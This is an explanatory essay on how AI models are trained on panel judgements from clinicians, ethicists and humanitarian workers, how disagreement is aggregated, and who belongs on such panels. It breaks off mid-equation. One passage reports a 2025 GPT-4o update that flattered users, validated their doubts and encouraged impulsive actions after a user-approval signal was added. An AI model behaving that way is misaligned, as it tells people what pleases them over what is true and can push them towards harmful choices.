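# Training AI on the judgements of clinicians, ethicists and humanitarian workers: whose views count and how disagreement is handled

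## From human judgements to a model's judgements

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text and then learn from people's judgements which continuations are better. Developers turn these judgements into a training signal, which is any information used in training to make some responses more likely and others less likely. For questions about medicine or aid work, a developer may consult a stakeholder panel of people chosen for their profession, such as clinicians, ethicists and humanitarian workers, or because the decisions affect them, such as patients. Panel members often disagree, so someone has to decide what the model learns from their disagreement.

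In the Harvard Gazette interview *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*, Isaac Kohane, who chairs the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School, gave the example of a woman with severe anorexia who is vomiting. Her electrolytes look bad and her doctors hear no bowel sounds, though her heart rate and ECG are normal. She refuses food and says she will eat tomorrow. The Human Values Project, which Kohane founded to study the values embedded in clinical AI, asked doctors around the world whether to put in a feeding tube against her will. The doctors split 50-50, and so did the AI models. Kohane was speaking in round numbers and did not say how many doctors answered, so the figure suggests deep division but is not a precise measurement.

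Organisations such as hospitals typically deploy only one model, as Kohane points out, and each model has its own consistent leaning. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found that models tended to repeat the same recommendation even on cases that divided physicians, and that models free to decline still recommended one of two options in about 99% of responses. Patients who consult a hospital's only model about the same question will therefore mostly get the same recommendation, whereas a patient who doubts a doctor's advice can ask another doctor.

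### How people's verdicts train a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. Value judgements enter even at this stage. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) note in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that developers choose the text and remove some of it, including erotic content in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4. Judging of the model's answers begins only in the next phase, post-training.

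*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of post-training. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. Developers have since added other kinds of training signal, but the outline is still standard.

**Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for this and the next step. It used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. The demonstrations therefore reflected the judgement of both the contractors who wrote the answers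 and the researchers who decided what a good contractor and a good answer looked like.

**Comparisons.** People then judge answers that the model has written. The basic unit is the preference comparison, a panel member's statement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker than comparing them pair by pair: a ranking of four yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. (Panel members can supply other things too, such as rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached.)

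The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. Write r(x) and r(y) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. The reward model's prediction that a person will prefer x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

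Here the developer decides who does the comparing and what they should look for, and the second decision can matter as much as the first. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI's procedure put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluations, the researchers asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, saying these were what they really cared about. OpenAI's customers had written most of the prompts but did not rank any responses, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could have guessed wrong.

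In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No person judges these responses, so the reward model stands in for the panel on material the panel never saw. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training combines conflicting judgements, lists three generalisations this requires: to responses nobody compared, to prompts nobody read, and from the people who took part to a much wider population.

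Ouyang and colleagues tested the last of these leaps on a small scale. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four and checked the predictions against the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups that had supplied the training data. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence of whether an intensive-care nurse or a refugee would have made the same choices. The researchers acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and themselves.

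Reinforcement learning can also change the size of a disagreement. Developers normally add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it stood before this step, and a setting, which Halpern and colleagues write as β, controls how hard training pushes against that restraint. In the ideal case the arithmetic for two competing responses is short:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × gap in scores)

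Suppose one response to the anorexia case recommends the tube and another recommends that doctors respect the refusal. If a panel splits evenly, the reward model gives both the same score and the multiplier is 1, so the model still answers with whatever leaning it had already picked up from pretraining and the demonstrations. If the panel splits 60-40 for the tube and the model starts with even odds, the trained model recommends the tube 60% of the time with β at 1, and about 98% of the time with β at 10. Real training never reaches this ideal exactly, and Chandak and colleagues did not test what had caused the consistency they measured. Still, the calculation shows how a model can come to give one answer almost every time when only a modest majority of the panel preferred it.

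Developers now rarely rely on a single reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and says that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. Choosing the signals and their weights is therefore another decision about whose judgement counts. OpenAI wrote the document because an April 2025 update to GPT-4o went badly. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

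Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. It began withdrawing the update within days and said that launching it had been the wrong call. The episode is an unusually clear case of a company changing whose approval counted, and by how much, and a widely used model behaving differently as a result. It does not show that experts should always outrank users, since the testers had mostly worried about tone and style and had not identified the flattery as such.

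### Questions of fact and questions of value

A panel member's judgement depends partly on factual knowledge, such as how likely the woman with anorexia is to die this month without a tube, or how often forced feeding causes complications. Some doctors know these facts better than others, and a good study could show who was right. The judgement also depends on how much her refusal should count against her chance of a longer life, which no study can settle. Two doctors can therefore agree on every probability and still give opposite advice. Philosophers dispute whether questions of value also have correct answers, but even if they do, there is no agreed test for finding them, so a developer has no agreed way to tell a mistaken panel member from one who simply has a different view.

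Medicine has had a method for separating the two kinds of question since the 1950s. Decision analysis, as Yu and colleagues explain, assigns each possible outcome a probability, which is a matter of fact, and a utility, a number for how much a particular person values it. One way to measure a utility is the standard gamble. An interviewer asks a patient to choose between a guaranteed number of years in impaired health and a gamble that gives the same number of years in normal health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the patient has no preference. On a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1, that value of p is the utility of the impaired state.

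Two patients with the same condition might differ in how much risk they would take to be cured. One is indifferent between living with the condition and a gamble between normal health and death when the probability of normal health is p = 0.9, and the other when p = 0.6. A surgeon offers both an operation with an 80% chance of normal health and a 20% chance of death, which has an expected utility of 0.8 for either of them. The first patient should decline, because 0.8 is less than 0.9, and the second should accept, even though neither doubts the surgeon's figures. A model that has learned only which option "works" would give one of them the wrong advice.

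Two physicians describe a less stark version in the Los Angeles Times' *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026). An AI symptom checker flagged a retired teacher's heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication with monitoring suited those aims better and also had good evidence behind it. The AI lacked information about what mattered to this patient, though the physicians did not think it had got the medicine wrong. They also argue that AI cannot determine what a probability means to a particular person, but the anecdote does not support a claim that strong, since a system could at least ask.

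Many real disputes mix both kinds of question. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy, short but not remarkably so, whose parents are considering growth hormone. Experts differ over the hormone level that counts as a deficiency. His peak reading of 8 is below the usual American threshold of 10 but above the threshold of 7 common in many other countries. Yu and colleagues attribute at least as much of the controversy to how people weigh the result. An endocrinologist may think little or no extra height doesn't justify two years of daily injections. The boy may think even two centimetres would, and his insurer may disagree with both. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 this case, they could steer its output towards different values by telling it to take the part of the physician, the insurance company or the parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025)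 reports that Kohane presented a case in which changing the frame of reference changed the model's judgement, though the facts and the patient stayed the same. The user who writes the instructions can therefore also influence the model's judgements after the panel has finished its work.

A choice that looks technical can also depend on values. Doctors use a simple equation, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, to assess kidney function and decide who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting it for whether a patient was Black, because the adjustment brought the estimate closer to measured kidney function. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race. Statisticians can establish how accurate each version is, but not whether accuracy should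 have been the overriding aim. The people who first chose accuracy as the target made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

The anorexia case is mixed in the same way. Some doctors who favour the tube may believe that the illness has damaged the woman's ability to grasp her danger, in which case her refusal is not really a free choice. Others may accept that she understands and would still override her. Both groups mark the same response as better in a preference comparison, so the reward model receives identical data from them.

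Standard training methods treat all conflicting judgements alike. Halpern and colleagues observe that these methods rest on the assumption that people share an underlying intuition, which would make annotators interchangeable and their disagreement noise around a common truth. This is often sensible for factual questions, because independent errors tend to cancel out as more people answer. It is much harder to defend when half the panel would insert the tube and half would not. Fitting one score to both halves means choosing a compromise between them, so Halpern and colleagues describe it as a form of aggregation, like an election, whose voting rule is easy to overlook.

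### One seat on the evacuation flight

Conflicts of value are hardest to avoid in triage, the decision about who gets scarce care first. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) used triage to argue for an international effort to record how both lay people and professionals make such decisions. Later sections use a small constructed triage case to compare ways of handling disagreement.

A field hospital has one seat left on an evacuation flight and several patients who need it. A member of staff asks a model who should go. The developer has three candidate responses:

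- Response A recommends the patient with the most to gain from evacuation.
- Response B sets out the considerations and refers the choice to the local triage team.
- Response C recommends the patient who is worst off.

A panel of 11 people ranks the three responses. They all accept the same prognosis for each patient, so they disagree only about values.

| Panel members | Number | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
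|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6 | A | B | C |
| Ethicists | 3 | B | C | A |
| Humanitarian workers | 2 | C | B | A |

The rankings in this illustration are invented and are not data about what these professions believe. No real profession would vote as a block, and the doctors in the anorexia case disagreed with each other.

If the developer follows OpenAI's procedure, each ranking becomes three preference comparisons, so a clinician's ranking becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. The panel supplies 33 comparisons, of which 18 come from clinicians because the developer invited six of them. Unless the developer records who made each comparison, the reward model cannot distinguish an ethicist's judgement from a clinician's.

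## Which groups have a claim to be asked, and how far a panel represents them

The panel in the triage example has six clinicians, three ethicists and two humanitarian workers, but nobody who might need the seat. A developer could justify including a group by its technical knowledge, experience of the setting, accountability for the outcome, skill in moral reasoning, or the fact that the decision affects its members. These grounds favour different people, and some justify a say over only part of the question. Researchers have studied aid workers and aid recipients far less than doctors and philosophers, so the case for consulting them rests mostly on argument rather than evidence.

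### Knowledge, experience and accountability

A group's claim to be asked is easiest to defend when it rests on technical knowledge. Whoever decides which patient gets the evacuation seat needs to know how likely each patient is to survive with and without the flight, and clinicians can estimate this better than anyone else. Humanitarian workers know other relevant facts, such as whether another flight is coming and whether the road to the nearest surgical hospital is open. A patient who has lived with a disease for 20 years may be the best judge of which symptoms are bearable. Ethicists usually have no special knowledge of these matters.

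Technical knowledge gives someone authority only over the facts, but a person comparing responses by preference judges both their medical content and their values. A developer who recruits clinicians for their medical knowledge and then has them rank whole responses is giving them more say over values than that knowledge justifies.

Experience of the setting is harder to define, because people who have it often cannot put it into words. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) argue in *Rethinking Moral Expertise* that the debate over moral experts needs an account of expertise that includes such tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing something. A nurse in a field hospital may realise that a mother will refuse to let her child fly alone. An aid worker may realise that evacuating a fighter from one side of a conflict could make the hospital lose access to the other side. A professor of ethics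 or a consultant in a well-equipped city hospital could easily miss both.

Experience also depends on where someone works. An experienced doctor whose intensive care unit always has empty beds knows little about rationing. People can also get used to bad practices as well as learn from good ones. Experience is therefore a reason to ask people who work where the model will be used, whatever their job title, and a much weaker reason to recruit from a profession at large.

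Accountability can also give people a claim to be asked, because it seems unfair to hold them responsible for decisions they could not influence. A doctor who makes a bad decision can lose a lawsuit or a licence. Aid workers answer to their employers, donors and the authorities of the country they work in, though often only weakly to the people they serve. Ethicists mostly advise while someone else decides. Patients have no professional responsibility, but in many countries a competent adult can legally refuse treatment, which gives patients a kind of authority over their own care that no doctor has.

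Having to answer for a decision makes people careful, but it can also make them defensive. A doctor worried about a lawsuit may prefer the response that is easiest to justify in court. The bigger problem is that panel members aren't held accountable for their judgements once a model is trained on them. A doctor who grades a model's responses is not treating anyone, and a licensing board is unlikely to trace a hospital's later mistake back to that grade. The doctor treating the patient remains responsible and probably never sat on the panel. So if accountability gives anyone a claim to be asked, it gives one to the clinicians who will have to use the model.

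### Are ethicists moral experts?

Ethicists' main claim is that they reason better about moral questions, which philosophers have debated for decades. The modern debate starts with *Moral Experts* (1972), in which Peter Singer attacked the view, then influential among philosophers, that there is no moral expertise. A. J. Ayer had written that it was "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. C. D. Broad had written that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong that the general public lacks.

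Ayer thought that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. There could be no moral experts if this meant that everyone's moral views were equally good, but Singer replied that few philosophers held so crude a version of the theory. He gave more attention to Gilbert Ryle's argument that people cannot forget the difference between right and wrong as they might forget a date, but can only stop caring about it. Ryle inferred that an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer answered that being honest is often simple, but that values can conflict. Someone overpaid by a wealthy man might wonder whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief, and caring about doing right is not enough to decide.

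Singer then wrote that settling a moral question requires a person to gather information, work out which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position and guard against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat would want to know how much animals suffer, how farmers rear them and how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and would have to allow for their own appetite. Singer concluded that people who are familiar with moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time should reach soundly based conclusions more often than people who are unfamiliar with them and have little time.

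Nurses could have the same information and time, however, if a developer briefed them and paid them to spend a week on the evacuation case. Philosophers' particular advantage is their familiarity with concepts and arguments, and Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, gives a clearer idea of what it can achieve. He explains that in much of his work he argues that people's beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most of them do not condemn people who fail to save a child in a developing country at a similar cost. Singer accepts that this argument leaves people a choice, because they could avoid his conclusion by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child in the pond drown.

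An ethicist on the triage panel could do the same kind of work. Suppose the clinicians favour the patient with the most to gain in this case and the patient who is worst off in another, and cannot name a relevant difference between the cases. The ethicist can point out that they have to give up one of the two judgements. It is still up to the clinicians to decide which one, and there is no obvious reason for the ethicist's vote on that question to count for more than theirs.

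Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022), in *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. Most thought philosophers are also better at judging them, but they disagreed more about this. These answers are weak evidence of philosophers' expertise because the respondents were assessing their own profession. Philosophers who sit on research ethics committees can be more modest. Those interviewed in *Philosophers in research ethics committees* did not regard themselves as ethics experts, a term they seem to have reserved for people who know better than others what is right, but they broadly agreed that their background gave them something to contribute.

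It is hard to check who makes better moral judgements because there is no agreed test for moral answers. *Limitations of Computational Morality* also raises this obstacle for AI meant to imitate human moral experts. Researchers can still check whether experts' verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of hypothetical cases shifted philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

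The two researchers then gave philosophers a better chance to resist the effect of case order. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Many people consider pushing worse, even though one person dies and five live either way. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% when the pushing case came first.

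Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the order of the cases affected philosophers less than it affected the comparison group. Some participants read a version with a trapdoor instead of the push. With both versions combined, 26% of ethics specialists rated their two cases as equal when they saw them in one order, and 56% did in the other. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that order affects specialists more.

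Wording mattered even more than order. Participants chose between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, or made a similar choice about a nuclear accident. Among the philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the text described the options by how many people would die, and 32% did when it described the same options by how many would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

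Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the problems, were experts on them or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand.

The shifts might be rational if, as the psychologist David Mandel suggested, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered that the same wording should then have had the same effect whenever participants read it. Preferences instead moved closer to 50-50 when a scenario came second.

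*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In a preregistered experiment, they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing shifted the judgements of both groups. The shift was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference could have been chance. Philosophers did better in one scenario, where a man can save five swimmers by luring a shark away, but the shark will kill a fisherman in its path. Whether the question mentioned the swimmers saved or the fisherman killed made a significant difference to laypeople but not to philosophers. Wiegmann and Horvath called this a genuine advantage, but one of them conceded in the discussion below their article that the laypeople's result would not remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once. They also point out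 that nobody can predict without experiments where philosophers will do better.

A better defence of the philosophers is that these experiments tested quick verdicts. Even participants with instructions to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case. Philosophers work on an argument for months and then their colleagues attack it, and Singer had claimed an advantage only for people with plenty of time. I find this persuasive as a defence of moral philosophy, but less so as a defence of

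 putting ethicists on a grading panel, where a member reads two responses and picks one in much the same conditions as the experiment. The evidence counts against giving ethicists extra influence as graders. It says little against asking them to draft principles or look for inconsistencies in other people's judgements.

### The people who live with the decision

Patients and aid recipients have a claim to be asked that doesn't depend on expertise. It rests on what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues that AI developers should begin with the people a system is most likely to harm, because those closest to the risks can identify specific faults, and fixing these faults protects everyone else too. She does not claim that these people represent everyone.

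The main alternative is to ask a random sample of the public, as citizens' assemblies do. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran forums with thousands of participants around the world, on questions such as whether people should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but thinks such forums tend to produce abstract answers and may dilute the concerns of the people with most at stake. Her concern about dilution is well founded when a condition is rare. If one person in 1,000 is on dialysis, a random assembly of 100 people has about a 10% chance of including any dialysis patients.

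It is less clear who counts as affected. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts all affected actors as stakeholders, which can include the general public. A triage model that allocates a seat on a flight affects the patients competing for it, their families, the staff who have to carry out the decision and the donors who pay for the flight. If all of them have an equal say, the patients become a small minority. If only the most affected have a say, someone has to decide who they are, and that is usually the developer.

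Lack of information, a common objection to consulting affected people, is a better reason to brief them than to leave them out. A patient may misunderstand a survival rate or believe in a treatment that doesn't work, but the standard gamble shows that patients can express their values without medical training if someone explains the options accurately. Bachmann and colleagues accept that many affected people will not be experts on the technology and suggest letting them deliberate before they answer. However, the wording of a briefing may influence the answers. If philosophers change their answers when the same outcome is described in deaths instead of lives saved, patients probably will too.

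Patients also have an interest in the outcome, since everyone waiting for the evacuation flight has good reason to favour a rule that gives them a seat. This matters less for a training panel, because it helps set a general policy rather than choosing passengers. A developer can ask people who might one day need a seat, before any of them knows who will.

Reaching people is a harder problem, especially in aid work. Refugees may have no reliable phone, speak a language that nobody at the developer speaks, or fear that criticism will cost them their rations. Unconscious patients and infants cannot answer at all. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups or other civil society organisations could represent the broader public, and a developer might similarly ask aid workers to speak for recipients. But aid workers are in a different position from recipients, and an organisation that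 depends on donors has interests of its own. The two humanitarian workers on the triage panel both put the worst-off patient first. Their rankings are evidence of what aid workers think, and a developer would have to ask some recipients to find out whether they agree.

### From a profession to a panel

Even a developer who has chosen the right groups can consult only a few of their members. A random panel can differ from its profession by chance, which is called sampling error. If 20% of clinicians hold a particular view about forced feeding, a panel of two randomly drawn clinicians has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of including nobody who holds it. For a panel of ten, the chance is 11%.

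These figures assume that every clinician is equally likely to be drawn. Developers actually recruit from a list, such as a hospital's staff or a contractor's database, and holders of the view may be scarce on it. That is selection bias, and it changes the odds considerably:

| Graders on the panel | Chance that none holds the view, if 20% of the list does | If 5% of the list does | If nobody on the list does |
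|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 28% | 100% |

Including a view is easier than measuring how common it is. If a panel of 25 splits as evenly as it can, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.20

or about 20 points either way. The profession as a whole could plausibly lean 70-30 in either direction. If only 25 doctors had answered Kohane's question about the woman with anorexia, their 50-50 split would have been compatible with a large majority for the tube or a large majority against it. The margin shrinks with the square root of the panel's size, so 100 graders bring it down to 10 points and 400 to five.

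Adding more graders doesn't correct a biased list. Suppose a profession is evenly divided but 70% of the people on the developer's list favour the tube. A panel of 25 will typically report about 70%, give or take 18 points. A panel of 2,500 will report about 70%, give or take two, which looks far more trustworthy but is still about 20 points too high. Statisticians can give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in a sample, but not to groups missing from it entirely.

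A survey of American bioethicists by Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), reported in *Bioethicists Today*, shows how sampling error compares with error from non-response. *Survey: bioethicists’ views on bioethical issues* explains that the researchers tried to contact everyone who had presented at the field's main annual conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a US bioethics training programme. Of the 1,713 people they contacted, 824 completed the survey, a good response for this kind of survey. Among them, 59% thought it permissible for clinicians to help patients end their own lives, with a sampling error of at most about three points. If all 889 people who did not complete the survey disagreed, the true share among those contacted would be 28%, and if they all agreed it would be 80%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true share cannot be calculated from the number of respondents.

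The wording of survey questions adds another uncertainty. Most respondents said that preventing a death was equally important at any age, a view that would matter a great deal in triage. One of the researchers behind the survey suspected that some chose this answer because they found it hard to pick between a 25-year-old, a ten-year-old and a one-year-old, and that many more would have rejected the idea if asked about it directly.

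Pierson and colleagues also found that bioethicists are more likely than the American public to consider abortion permissible and less likely to approve of paying organ donors. The field is far less diverse than the US population and less diverse than other academic disciplines. Pierson told Kusterbeck, a journalist, that a homogeneous field lacks the range of experience it needs and loses legitimacy. How much this matters to a developer depends on why it invited ethicists. A gap between ethicists and the public might reflect the skilled reasoning the developer wants, but it is a serious defect if the developer is using ethicists as substitutes for patients. Bioethicists' general moral commitments also predicted their views on particular issues in the survey, so a developer's choice of which ethicists to invite partly determines the answers it gets.

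For international panels, developers tend to report how many countries their experts come from, as OpenAI does with its physician network, but that number doesn't show how many experts come from each country. A panel of 200 clinicians from 50 countries could have 151 members from the United States and one from each of the other 49. Its only Nigerian member might be a senior surgeon at a private hospital in Lagos, or might have emigrated years ago. In either case, one person's answers can't show how Nigerian doctors differ among themselves.

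Rank can matter as much as nationality. A panel of specialists leaves out the nurses who insert feeding tubes and the junior doctors on duty at night, and a panel of international aid staff leaves out the local workers who often know the patients' families. Grading tasks also favour people who read English comfortably, have a reliable internet connection and can spare the time. Clinicians who dislike medical AI may be the least likely to volunteer to train it, and their objections are among those a developer most needs to hear. A useful description of a panel would give the number of members from each country and rank, how the developer found them and how many people declined to join.

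### When participation is only for show

Affected people can sit on a panel and still have no influence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works with civil society groups, complains that developers typically consult these groups only after a product exists. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* sets three conditions for better consultation. It needs a purpose beyond the developer's interests, it has to include a range of people early enough for them to affect decisions, and participants should be able to see what changed because of them.

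ECNL tested its approach with the social media platform Discord and with the City of Amsterdam, which was developing bicycles that scan public spaces with image-recognition software. It reports that residents' input led to concrete changes in the Amsterdam system and increased their trust that the city would act on feedback. This is encouraging, but ECNL was assessing its own method. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They warn that approaches vary enormously and that it is still hard to tell how much real power any of them gives participants.

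Preference comparisons are especially prone to this problem because the developer writes both the question and the possible answers. If the developer of the triage model added four former patients to its panel, they could rank responses A, B and C, but they couldn't propose a lottery for the seat, and nobody would ask them whether a hospital should put this question to a chatbot at all. Bachmann and colleagues treat that last question as the first decision on which a developer should seek collective input, well before anyone labels data. If the developer had already settled it and written the responses, the former patients could only change how those responses scored, yet the developer could truthfully say it had consulted patients.

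## How the professions weigh values differently

In the invented triage panel, the clinicians put the patient with the most to gain first, the humanitarian workers put the worst-off patient first, and the ethicists left the choice to the local team. Medicine and aid work have written principles that start from different places, but those principles don't produce rankings this clear-cut. Researchers have measured doctors' priorities far more thoroughly than those of ethicists or humanitarian workers, so it is easier to show how much doctors differ from each other than how much the professions differ.

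### Two sets of principles

Many doctors and medical ethicists learn principlism, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Its four principles are autonomy (respecting patients' own informed decisions), beneficence (acting in their best interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including when there isn't enough care for everyone). Each principle is binding unless a weightier one overrides it, and, as Chandak and colleagues point out, principlism deliberately does not rank them. Two doctors can conscientiously apply it to the woman with anorexia and give opposite advice.

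Aid workers have a different list, drawn from the seven Fundamental Principles that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement adopted in 1965. Four of these now guide aid work well beyond the movement. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first, whatever their nationality, religion or politics. Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict or in political controversies, and independence means keeping decisions about aid free from political control. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, commits itself in its charter to neutrality and medical ethics, so its doctors work under both lists.

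The humanitarian principles overlap with those of principlism, since humanity resembles beneficence and impartiality is one version of justice. But they include no close counterpart to autonomy, and they add neutrality, which principlism lacks. The Red Cross justifies neutrality as a practical way to keep the trust of all sides. An aid worker may therefore treat a decision's effect on the next aid convoy as a moral reason, while a clinician considering one patient might dismiss it as politics.

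A doctor's duty to the patient in front of her can conflict with impartial allocation across a population. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva has doctors pledge to make their patient's health and well-being their first consideration. Suppose a surgeon has spent three days keeping a man alive and he needs the only evacuation seat, but a clinic across the front line radios that it has a patient in greater need. Her pledge gives her a reason to argue for the man on her ward, but under impartiality he has no extra claim for having reached her first. Hospitals can ease the conflict by having someone other than the treating doctor decide the allocation. A panel member who imagines being the surgeon may still prefer a different response from one who imagines being the triage officer.

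The World Medical Association's advice for disasters is closer to the triage officer's view. The association tells doctors to set priorities that save the greatest number of lives, and accepts that they may have to leave patients whose injuries are beyond the care available. The Red Cross rule puts the most urgent cases first. The two usually agree, because urgent patients often have the most to gain, but they can differ when the most urgent patient is likely to die even with the flight. Response A is closer to the disaster advice and response C to the Red Cross rule. A doctor who works for an aid organisation has reason to take both seriously, so we can't tell from her job title which response she will choose.

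Neutrality can also conflict with speaking out about abuse. Staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the part of the Red Cross movement that works in armed conflicts, normally raise abuses privately with the responsible authorities, because public criticism could lose them access to prisoners and the wounded. MSF's founders included French doctors who had worked with the Red Cross during the Nigerian civil war and objected to its silence. MSF considers bearing witness part of its job. In 1985 the Ethiopian government expelled MSF's French section after it publicly criticised the government for forcibly resettling famine victims. The World Medical Association also calls on doctors to document and denounce torture.

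Suppose a nurse asks a model what to do after soldiers beat a patient on her ward. A Red Cross delegate might prefer that the model recommend speaking privately to the soldiers' commander. An MSF coordinator might want to go public if private appeals had already failed, and a doctor from a city hospital might expect an immediate report to the police. All three could agree that the beating was wrong but disagree about how much weight to give the hospital's future patients when deciding whether to expose it. A developer who recruits all its humanitarian workers from one organisation may therefore hear only one side of a dispute within the profession.

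### Inferring values from doctors' choices

Codes and charters record what organisations ask of their members, but members may act differently. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' decisions diverged from the values they professed. They designed an instrument, VALUEPRISM, to infer values from decisions instead. It consists of 50 cases, each with a short patient history and two medically reasonable recommendations.

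One case concerns a girl born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, perhaps with serious lifelong impairment, but it is too early to know how serious. Her parents want to continue all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that the procedures and sedation are disproportionate. The doctor has to choose between continuing intensive care with a new central line and removing the breathing tube to give comfort care. Hospital policy and state law permit either.

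OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, starting from patient cases in the medical literature. Of the 287 drafts that passed automated checks, physicians reviewed 110 and rejected 60. They rejected some because the answer depended mainly on clinical evidence, and others because the dilemma disappeared once it was clear who had the authority to decide. At least two physicians approved each case that remained.

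Every option has a tag for each of the four principles: +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. In a psychiatric emergency, for instance, holding a patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers excluded cases in which one option was better on every principle, so each choice means giving something up on at least one of them. The people and models answering the cases do not see the tags.

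Twenty-five physicians in the United States, from trainees to emeritus professors, answered all 50 cases. In 24 of the cases, neither option had more than 70% support. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.244. These doctors would probably agree much more often in everyday practice, since the researchers had filtered out cases with an obvious answer. Still, the result shows that members of one profession in one country can disagree widely over values even when they all read the same facts.

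To work out what lay behind the choices, the researchers fitted one weight, w, for each principle:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

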